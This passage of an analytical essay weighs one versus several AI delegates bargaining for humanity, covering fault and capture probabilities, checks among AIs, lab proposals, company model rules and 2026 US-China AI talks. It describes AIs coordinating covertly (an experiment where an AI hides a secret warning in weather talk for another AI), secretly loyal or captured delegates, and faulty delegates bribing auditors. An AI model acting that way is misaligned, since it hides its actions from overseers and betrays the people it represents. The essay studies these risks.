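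Faulty and captured delegates do different kinds of harm. In the earlier example of a war over 100 units, a captured delegate would still try to get the 30 units that Nash's rule gives the human side, because its captors want them. The rest of humanity might get nothing from those units, but the captors would presumably insist on an Earth that humans can live on, which a faulty delegate might fail to secure.

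### How likely is a bad delegate?

Suppose each delegate has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, independently of the others. If humanity sends five, the chance that at least one is faulty is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵), and the chance that all five are faulty is 0.001 per cent (0.1⁵). Sending five delegates instead of one therefore makes it about four times as likely that humanity has a faulty delegate, but ten thousand times less likely that it has no sound one.

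Real faults probably wouldn't be independent. Developers tend to use similar training methods and data, so one mistake could affect every delegate. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a flaw common to all five, the chance that at least one is faulty rises only from 41 to 44 per cent, but the chance that all five are faulty rises from 0.001 to 5.001 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001).

The table includes the shared flaw and shows what happens as the number of delegates grows.

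| Delegates | At least one is faulty | All are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 43.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 5.0% |

Adding a second delegate greatly reduces the chance of having no sound delegate, and a third brings it close to the minimum. After that, each extra delegate mostly raises the chance that at least one is faulty.

To get the chance that all five delegates are faulty below 5 per cent, humans would have to build them in different ways, which could make each one less reliable. Suppose using five separate training methods cut the chance of a shared flaw to 1 per cent, but each method was less well tested, so each delegate's own chance of a fault rose to 15 per cent. The chance that all five were faulty would drop to about 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one was faulty would rise to 56 per cent.

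### Weakest links and best shots

Whether the 44 per cent or the 5 per cent matters more depends on how much damage one faulty delegate can do and whether a sound one can stop it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished weakest-link problems from best-shot problems, which Varian illustrates with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Defending a city with one wall of uneven height is a weakest-link problem because the city's safety depends on the wall's lowest point, while defending a city with several walls is a best-shot problem if only the highest wall matters.

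If any one delegate can start a war, release an engineered disease or sign away everyone's claim to the asteroid belt, humanity has a weakest-link problem. One delegate is then safer than five, because the chance of disaster is 14.5 per cent with one and 43.9 per cent with five. But if one sound delegate can expose or block whatever the others do, humanity has a best-shot problem, and having five delegates instead of one reduces the chance of disaster from 14.5 to 5.0 per cent.

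The rules for approving deals can turn a weakest-link problem, where one faulty delegate is enough to cause failure, into a best-shot problem, where one sound delegate is enough to prevent it. Suppose that faulty delegates always approve ruinous deals and reject good ones, and that sound delegates do the opposite.

| Who must approve a deal | A ruinous deal can pass | A good deal can fail |
|---|---|---|
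| The only delegate | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Any one of five | 43.9% | 5.0% |
| At least three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All five | 5.0% | 43.9% |

If every delegate has a veto, one sound delegate can stop a ruinous deal, but one faulty delegate can also stop a good deal, which may be just as bad if the alternative is war. Majority approval makes it hard for one faulty delegate to force a ruinous deal or block a good one. Its main drawback is that a majority can sacrifice a minority's interests, even when every delegate is sound. It also works only if rivals refuse to treat one delegate's signature as binding on everyone, and only for actions that need approval, so it can't stop a delegate that controls its own missiles from firing them.

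Varian also shows that in a weakest-link problem, nobody benefits from being more careful than the least careful party, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the standard for all. If costs vary, adding parties makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs of care. A faction that was short of money or in a hurry could therefore make every faction's delegate less safe.

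In a best-shot problem, parties are tempted to leave the work to someone else. Suppose an investigation that exposes a faulty delegate would cost 12 units and be worth 10 to each of five factions. It would be worth 50 units to them together, but no faction would pay for it alone. So having five delegates that could check one another doesn't ensure that any of them will.

Making people pay for the damage they cause doesn't always solve the weakest-link problem. Varian finds that, in general, a court must set a standard of care and make only those who fall below it pay. Factions with separate delegates might similarly need a common safety standard and someone able to enforce it.

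### The case for several

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, takes the United States Constitution as a model for living with AIs. The founders gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another, accepting slower government to avoid tyranny. The chapter proposes a similar framework, in which many specialised AIs hold one another in check, because preventing the worst outcomes is more realistic than building a single system with exactly the right goals. Each AI would have an interest in preserving the framework as long as that AI was small compared with all the others.

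Foresight Institute also argues that a plan for one dominant AI could cause a war before the AI existed. A nuclear-armed country might attack if it believed, even wrongly, that another was about to gain control of the world. A single delegate with a narrow mandate would be less frightening, but only if other countries believed the mandate would stay narrow.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, recommended that a group of democracies set up a network of laboratories to build AIs that could defend humanity against dangerous ones. The laboratories would be mostly publicly funded nonprofits, independent of any one government, and their rules would forbid them from seeking military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set safety standards. The laboratories would share their progress with one another but keep much of it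 secret from everyone else, so that attackers couldn't design ways around the defences.

The network protects against both kinds of failure. If one laboratory produced a dangerous AI, it would face several good AIs at least as capable. If one of the democracies became a dictatorship, the others could use comparable AIs to resist it. Bengio adds that unchecked rulers tend to be overconfident in their own worldview, which makes them more likely to make unsafe decisions about AI.

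In this design, the laboratories have to share their discoveries to keep their AIs equally capable, but sharing methods also spreads mistakes. It would raise the chance of a common flaw, the main risk that remains with several delegates, above the 5 per cent used in the earlier arithmetic. Secrecy makes this worse because fewer outsiders can look for the flaw. The laboratories might do better to share their tests and results while training their AIs in different ways.

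Protection against capture is the strongest argument for having several delegates. Forethought judges the risk of a coup to be significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI, because nobody else would have AIs good enough to resist the coup and few outsiders would have the skill to detect a secret loyalty in the project's AI. Its recommendations include buying military AI from several independent providers, letting outside auditors examine the training data as well as the finished AI, and dividing command so that no one person controls enough military AIs to seize power.

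Having several delegates helps less if one is far ahead of the others. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army can choose among several AI advisers, but most of its staff use the best one. A few officers hack that adviser and have it tell everyone at once that a coup already has wide support. Nominally independent systems can also share weaknesses if the same AI designed them all. A secret loyalty in that AI could capture every delegate, and a shared training mistake could make them all faulty.

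The delegates also need different ways of checking one another for faults or capture. Suppose one of five has been captured and each of the other four has an even chance of discovering it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent if they search independently, but only 50 per cent if they all rely on the same test. If the captured delegate is much more capable than the rest, it may know how to pass every test.

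### The case for one

Those who prefer a single AI argue that defence is often harder than attack. A disease might kill millions before anyone could design a cure, and an AI might get its way by threatening a few people in important positions. If they are right, a sound delegate often couldn't undo what a faulty one had done, and each additional delegate would add to the risk of disaster. A bad commitment can be equally hard to undo. If one delegate promised to fire on any ship entering a disputed region, and wrote the promise into its code to make it credible, the others might be unable to prevent the resulting war.

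A single delegate could also receive all the care that developers would otherwise divide among several. Suppose pooling their safety work halved both the 10 per cent chance of an individual fault and the 5 per cent chance of a flaw in the common methods. A single delegate's chance of being faulty would drop from 14.5 to 7.4 per cent. That is still higher than the chance that five separate delegates are all faulty, but far below the 44 per cent chance that at least one of them is.

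Developers of separate delegates might also race one another and cut corners. If racing raised each delegate's own chance of a fault from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of five was faulty would rise from 44 to 69 per cent. The chance that all five were faulty would hardly change, unless racing led every developer to skip the same test.

Having more delegates also gives a rival more chances to corrupt one. If a rival had a 20 per cent chance of corrupting a single delegate, its chance of corrupting any particular one of five would have to be below about 4.4 per cent to keep the risk of at least one being corrupted under 20 per cent. Factions with much less money to spend on security than others could find that difficult.

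### Should there be one Western project?

The most detailed debate on these tradeoffs is about who should build AI rather than who should bargain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or closing all but the leading one. A merger would reduce the number of possible delegates, though not to one, because China would still have its own AI. It raises the same questions about faults and capture.

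A merger would end the race between Western companies, but this might not improve safety much. Regulators could slow the race without a merger, and competition encourages companies to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling American computing power could increase the United States' lead and give it more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had justified a merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

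Merging AI projects into one could also improve or worsen security. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them. But it would also be a more attractive target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought concludes that the single project's AI would probably be harder to steal, but that China would try harder to steal it. A merger might therefore do more to keep the technology from terrorists than from China.

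The clearest effect of a single project would be to concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor able to expose its abuses, less reason to sell its best AIs to others, and closer ties to the US government. It could be required to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but Forethought points out that such rules are easier to abandon than competition is to escape. A monopoly that ignores its own rules may simply become more powerful, without the risk of bankruptcy that a company faces when it ignores its competitors.

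Largely for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. They put the risk of catastrophe from AIs with the wrong goals at under 10 per cent, lower than many others do, and accept that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. They also think that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen. For example, a central project might only train and test models, and share versions close to its best with several companies. Delegates built this way would have different owners but could all inherit a flaw from the model they were based on.

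Critics replied that more projects mean more chances to build a dangerous AI. Defenders of the note answered that one responsible developer could help everyone by finding a reliable way to align AIs, or by producing strong evidence that a common training method makes them dangerous. Both could be right at different times. While AIs are still weak enough for people to correct their mistakes, safety may be a best-shot problem, in which one developer's discovery can benefit all the others. Once an AI can design a weapon that nobody can stop, safety may become a weakest-link problem, in which one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

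Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the benefits and drawbacks of a project shared among countries and describes the version its author prefers. Sharing control might make it less likely that one government captures the project. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improved quickly enough. In that case, countries that thought they were only setting up a research programme would also have been choosing who governs them.

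Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a world with a single dominant AI is safe only if its developers align it perfectly on the first attempt. He thinks several AIs are more likely to share power, though this depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberwarfare. The makers of a single delegate might also have only one chance to get it right if its first major deal were permanent.

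In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects that centralising access lets a few private companies decide who can work on the most capable systems. He proposes a shared research programme with enough resources to compete with those companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) also objects to private control, but wants governments to take over the companies. That would protect a delegate from private owners but increase the danger Hadshar and Davidson fear most, since the government would have fewer independent institutions to restrain it.

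Part of the disagreement is about which disaster to prevent. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to AIs. Having fewer powerful AIs reduces the risk of chaos but increases the risk of concentrated power. Its effect on the risk of losing control depends on whether sound AIs can contain a faulty one.

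### Would checks among AIs protect humans?

Checks and balances mainly protect those who take part in them. The US Constitution divided power among Congress, the president, the courts and the states, but slavery survived under it for more than seventy years, because enslaved people had no share in that power. Critics of the plan to bring AIs into human institutions compare humans to orangutans, which gain little from the rules that stop people from robbing one another. AIs could likewise keep one another from taking over while all taking what they wanted from humans.

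AI delegates could also coordinate without humans noticing. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI knew damaging inside information about Microsoft. It had instructions to keep the information secret but could discuss the weather. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers found this cryptic, but another AI understood the warning and changed its recommendation.

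The main reply to this objection is that orangutans have no loyal superintelligence to represent them, whereas humans would have their delegates. The objection is therefore most serious if every delegate is faulty, which is unlikely unless they share a flaw. If all of them were faulty, humans would have no protection, but the same would be true if humans had only one delegate and it was faulty.

A sound delegate might still protect only its own faction, so a faulty delegate could bribe it to keep quiet. Suppose one of five delegates is faulty, and exposing it would save each of the other four factions 5 units. If only one delegate could discover the fault, the faulty delegate could buy its silence for just over 5, although the four factions together would lose 20. If all four could discover it, the faulty delegate would have to pay each of them, for a total of just over 20. A faulty delegate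 that stood to gain 15 could therefore afford to bribe one delegate but not four.

Humans could make such bargains harder by controlling some of the checks themselves. They could require delegates to publish any evidence of a fault, reward the first delegate to report it, and let courts or parliaments suspend a delegate while they investigated. But people would often need AI help to judge the evidence, and a faulty delegate might persuade them that its accuser was at fault instead.

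Humanity could authorize one AI delegate to make commitments and have several AI auditors, without that authority, read its code and report to the public. A faulty auditor could raise a false alarm but couldn't commit humanity to a ruinous deal, and one sound auditor might be enough to expose a bad delegate. The auditors would have to be about as capable as the delegate, and at least some would need different developers and training methods, because an auditor with the same flaw as the delegate might not notice it.

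## Which arrangement are governments and companies building?

At the end of 2026, humanity is on course to have several AI delegates rather than one, though nobody chose this. A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable AIs, and each company largely decides what values its models should have. No institution is responsible for building an AI that answers to humanity as a whole. Today's models aren't delegates, but the rules their makers write for them give some idea of whom a delegate from the same company would serve.

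### Whom today's models serve

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It names three kinds of principal, usually trusted in descending order: Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the people who use those products. Claude should also care about everyone else, but it doesn't work for them. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. A delegate that followed this approach would treat other factions decently but leave them to defend their own share.

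The constitution also forbids Claude to help any group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. A rule like this might have stopped the American AI in *AI 2027* from helping to overthrow China's government, unless the AI thought the new government would be legitimate. On questions of safety, Anthropic's official decisions take priority over other principals' wishes. Anthropic justifies this by its responsibility for Claude under current law and custom, not by any special wisdom. This is an argument from accountability, since courts and regulators can penalise Anthropic, but the people affected by Claude never authorised the company to choose Claude's values.

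OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, but the Model Spec tells models not to pursue that goal directly unless instructed to. This makes a model easier to control, but it also means that such a delegate would bargain for humanity only if whoever was instructing it wanted that.

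Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public for advice. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic draft principles for an experimental model. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how models should answer difficult questions, and it changed some of its rules as a result. But the companies decided which suggestions to adopt, and the participants could not overrule them.

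In China, the state sets some of the values of AI models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". Their models must not produce content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Under official standards, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. These rules cover models' output to the public, but a government that can dictate that output could probably also dictate the models' positions in a negotiation.

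The US government has mostly used its power as a customer. A July 2025 executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral.

### Do models favour their makers?

Researchers have found that language models from different regions often express different political views. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. The ratings differed between models from different regions, and the same model's ratings differed between languages. American models also differed from one another, mainly in how they rated people associated with progressive causes.

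The clearest differences concern Chinese politics. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 politically sensitive questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. In September 2025, a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

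A model can also favour its maker without being told to. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contentious question. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should find out what its maker thought, and the company changed the model's instructions.

Other evidence shows that a model's values can be biased against its maker's country. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated which values best explained the choices. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Forced choices like these can change with the wording of the question, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, OpenAI presumably didn't intend this preference, and a delegate that valued its own principal's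 people so little would be faulty in the sense used earlier.

These studies measure opinions, and a model gives up nothing by expressing one. A delegate's loyalty would matter most when it had to give up something for its principal. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre might still bargain badly for China. A better test would have the same model negotiate for its maker's country in some trials and against it in others, and compare the results.

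### Countries that want their own AI

Many governments outside the United States and China are paying for "sovereign" AI, meaning models or data centres that they or their own companies control. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model with openly documented training data. India funds companies to train models in Indian languages, and the European Union plans several very large data centres.

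Full independence is hard to achieve. In 2025 South Korea chose five teams to compete in building a national model from scratch. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, after finding that Naver's entry relied on part of a Chinese model. Most sovereign programmes also depend on American-designed chips. A country that relies on those chips might have to give in to an American demand even if its AI delegate were perfectly loyal.

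These programmes aim mainly to serve local languages, protect data and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. They could give more countries a delegate of their own, but most of those delegates would be unable to match their rivals. Countries with weaker models might do better to pool their computing power and share one delegate, which is close to what supporters of international projects want.

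### A shared project or many comparable AIs

The proposal closest to a single delegate is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis described in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and member countries would ban such work everywhere else. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that Miotti helped write, would prohibit superintelligence for twenty years and then pool countries' research in an international laboratory.

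Forethought's 2026 paper on an international project argues for a narrower membership, with the United States leading a coalition of democracies. One model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, so the United States had a majority at first and lost it as others joined. That history makes the idea more acceptable to the US government, but a project that started this way would at first answer mostly to one government.

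People who favour shared control argue that even a democracy could become autocratic once its rulers no longer needed human workers or soldiers. They also hope that countries with a stake in a common project would feel less need to race. But China might see a project restricted to democracies as an attempt to dominate it, and race harder.

The most detailed plan on the other side is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It is a story, but the group offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make laboratories more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Many people would then have years of experience with AIs of roughly human ability before anyone built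 something far more capable.

The deal depends on controlling chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the companies and factories that make advanced chips are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The two governments would tell them to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check compliance. Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power supplies that large data centres need. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. For every ten million chips, 150,000 would still be missing, more than the 100,000 in xAI's Colossus data centre when it opened in 2024.

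Plan A would reduce some dangers of having several delegates. If no AI were far ahead, the others would be more likely to catch one that was faulty or captured, and open research would help people find flaws the AIs shared. In AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario, by contrast, only the United States had a loyal AI at the highest level, and dozens of other governments were open to a rival's offers.

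One commenter on the plan pointed out that publishing research makes it easier to steal or misuse, and that nobody can make it secret again if the policy turns out to be a mistake. Bengio's proposed network of laboratories, mentioned in the previous section, would instead keep much of its work from outsiders.

Another reader, replying to AI Futures Project, doubted that the United States would leave such dangerous technology in private hands while making a deal with China about it. This reader expected presidential candidates to compete to take the toughest position, which could end with the government taking over the companies. The treaty might then leave one American AI and one Chinese AI, and most countries would again depend on another country's AI.

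Under the plan's forecast, AI would transform the economy even with the delay, and only 8 per cent of Americans would do paid work by the mid-2030s. According to a footnote, average real wealth would rise about 200-fold during that decade, or about 70 per cent a year. The average person would share in this partly through a Citizen's Dividend. Thompson's model suggests that without such a payment, people who had lost their wages would also lose most of what they could bargain with.

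The epilogue extends individual shares to property in space. One commenter doubted its assumptions about people who have little interest in owning such property. Someone who never expects to leave Earth might sell a distant star system for the price of a house. If owners could sell freely, a rival could buy their claims one at a time, as in the asteroid example, and an equal division might last only a few years. Rules against selling would prevent this, but they would also stop people from trading property they don't want for something they do. An equal share of the income from space, which nobody could sell in advance, would be safer than an equal share of the territory.

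Paying people a dividend also doesn't determine who represents them. Under Plan A, the United States and China would make the central bargain, and other countries would rely on them to honour it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though on a much smaller scale. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he called for AI to remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Donald Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and interprets this as opposition to new restrictions.

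Two days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept the ordinary name in its announcement, *Urgent* (2026). Neither government said which incidents would call for a warning. People had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

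American officials also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. That seems to rule out American support for a single delegate under international control for now.

Describing the agenda in a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

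Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations and that a human should always be involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

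This description of the agreement comes from Bessent. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. It resembles the red lines discussed earlier but lacks the precise wording a red line needs. An official is "involved" whether they approve a list of targets in a few seconds or study each target for a day.

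The agreement also covers what each country's AI may do to people, but not what it may promise another AI. In both of the AI Futures Project's stories about secret deals, the AIs divided space by negotiation, which a ban on autonomous attacks wouldn't have stopped. An incident channel might help more if each government promised to report any attempt by an AI to negotiate without its principal's knowledge. Bessent expects competition to continue in the meantime. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

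### Should people hand decisions to AI at all?

A delegate needs authority to make commitments, and in November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued publicly about how much authority any AI should have. The argument followed a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. In it, unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

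Mills also collected Amodei's public remarks. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described, as one possibility among several, an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using values derived from humans. In such an economy, whoever chose the AIs' values would have much of the power that Hibbard feared.

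Other executives took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. Ball had launched the team's blog in August with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post about how a free society can preserve individual rights and agency as AI advances.

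Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making different products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

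The two sides' stated positions are closer than they appear in the argument, since Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject government by AI. But their companies sell AIs that do more and more work unsupervised. Amodei defends this by distinguishing between governing and doing tasks. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it finish a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

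Negotiating for humanity falls partly on both sides of that line. It is a task with a beginning and an end, and a superintelligence would do it far better than a person. But the result could decide who owns the asteroid belt for thousands of years, and people usually reserve such decisions for governments. A government could keep the final decision by ratifying each deal, as with the spokesman described earlier. If the AI had to commit within seconds, though, people would have to make the political choices when they wrote its mandate.
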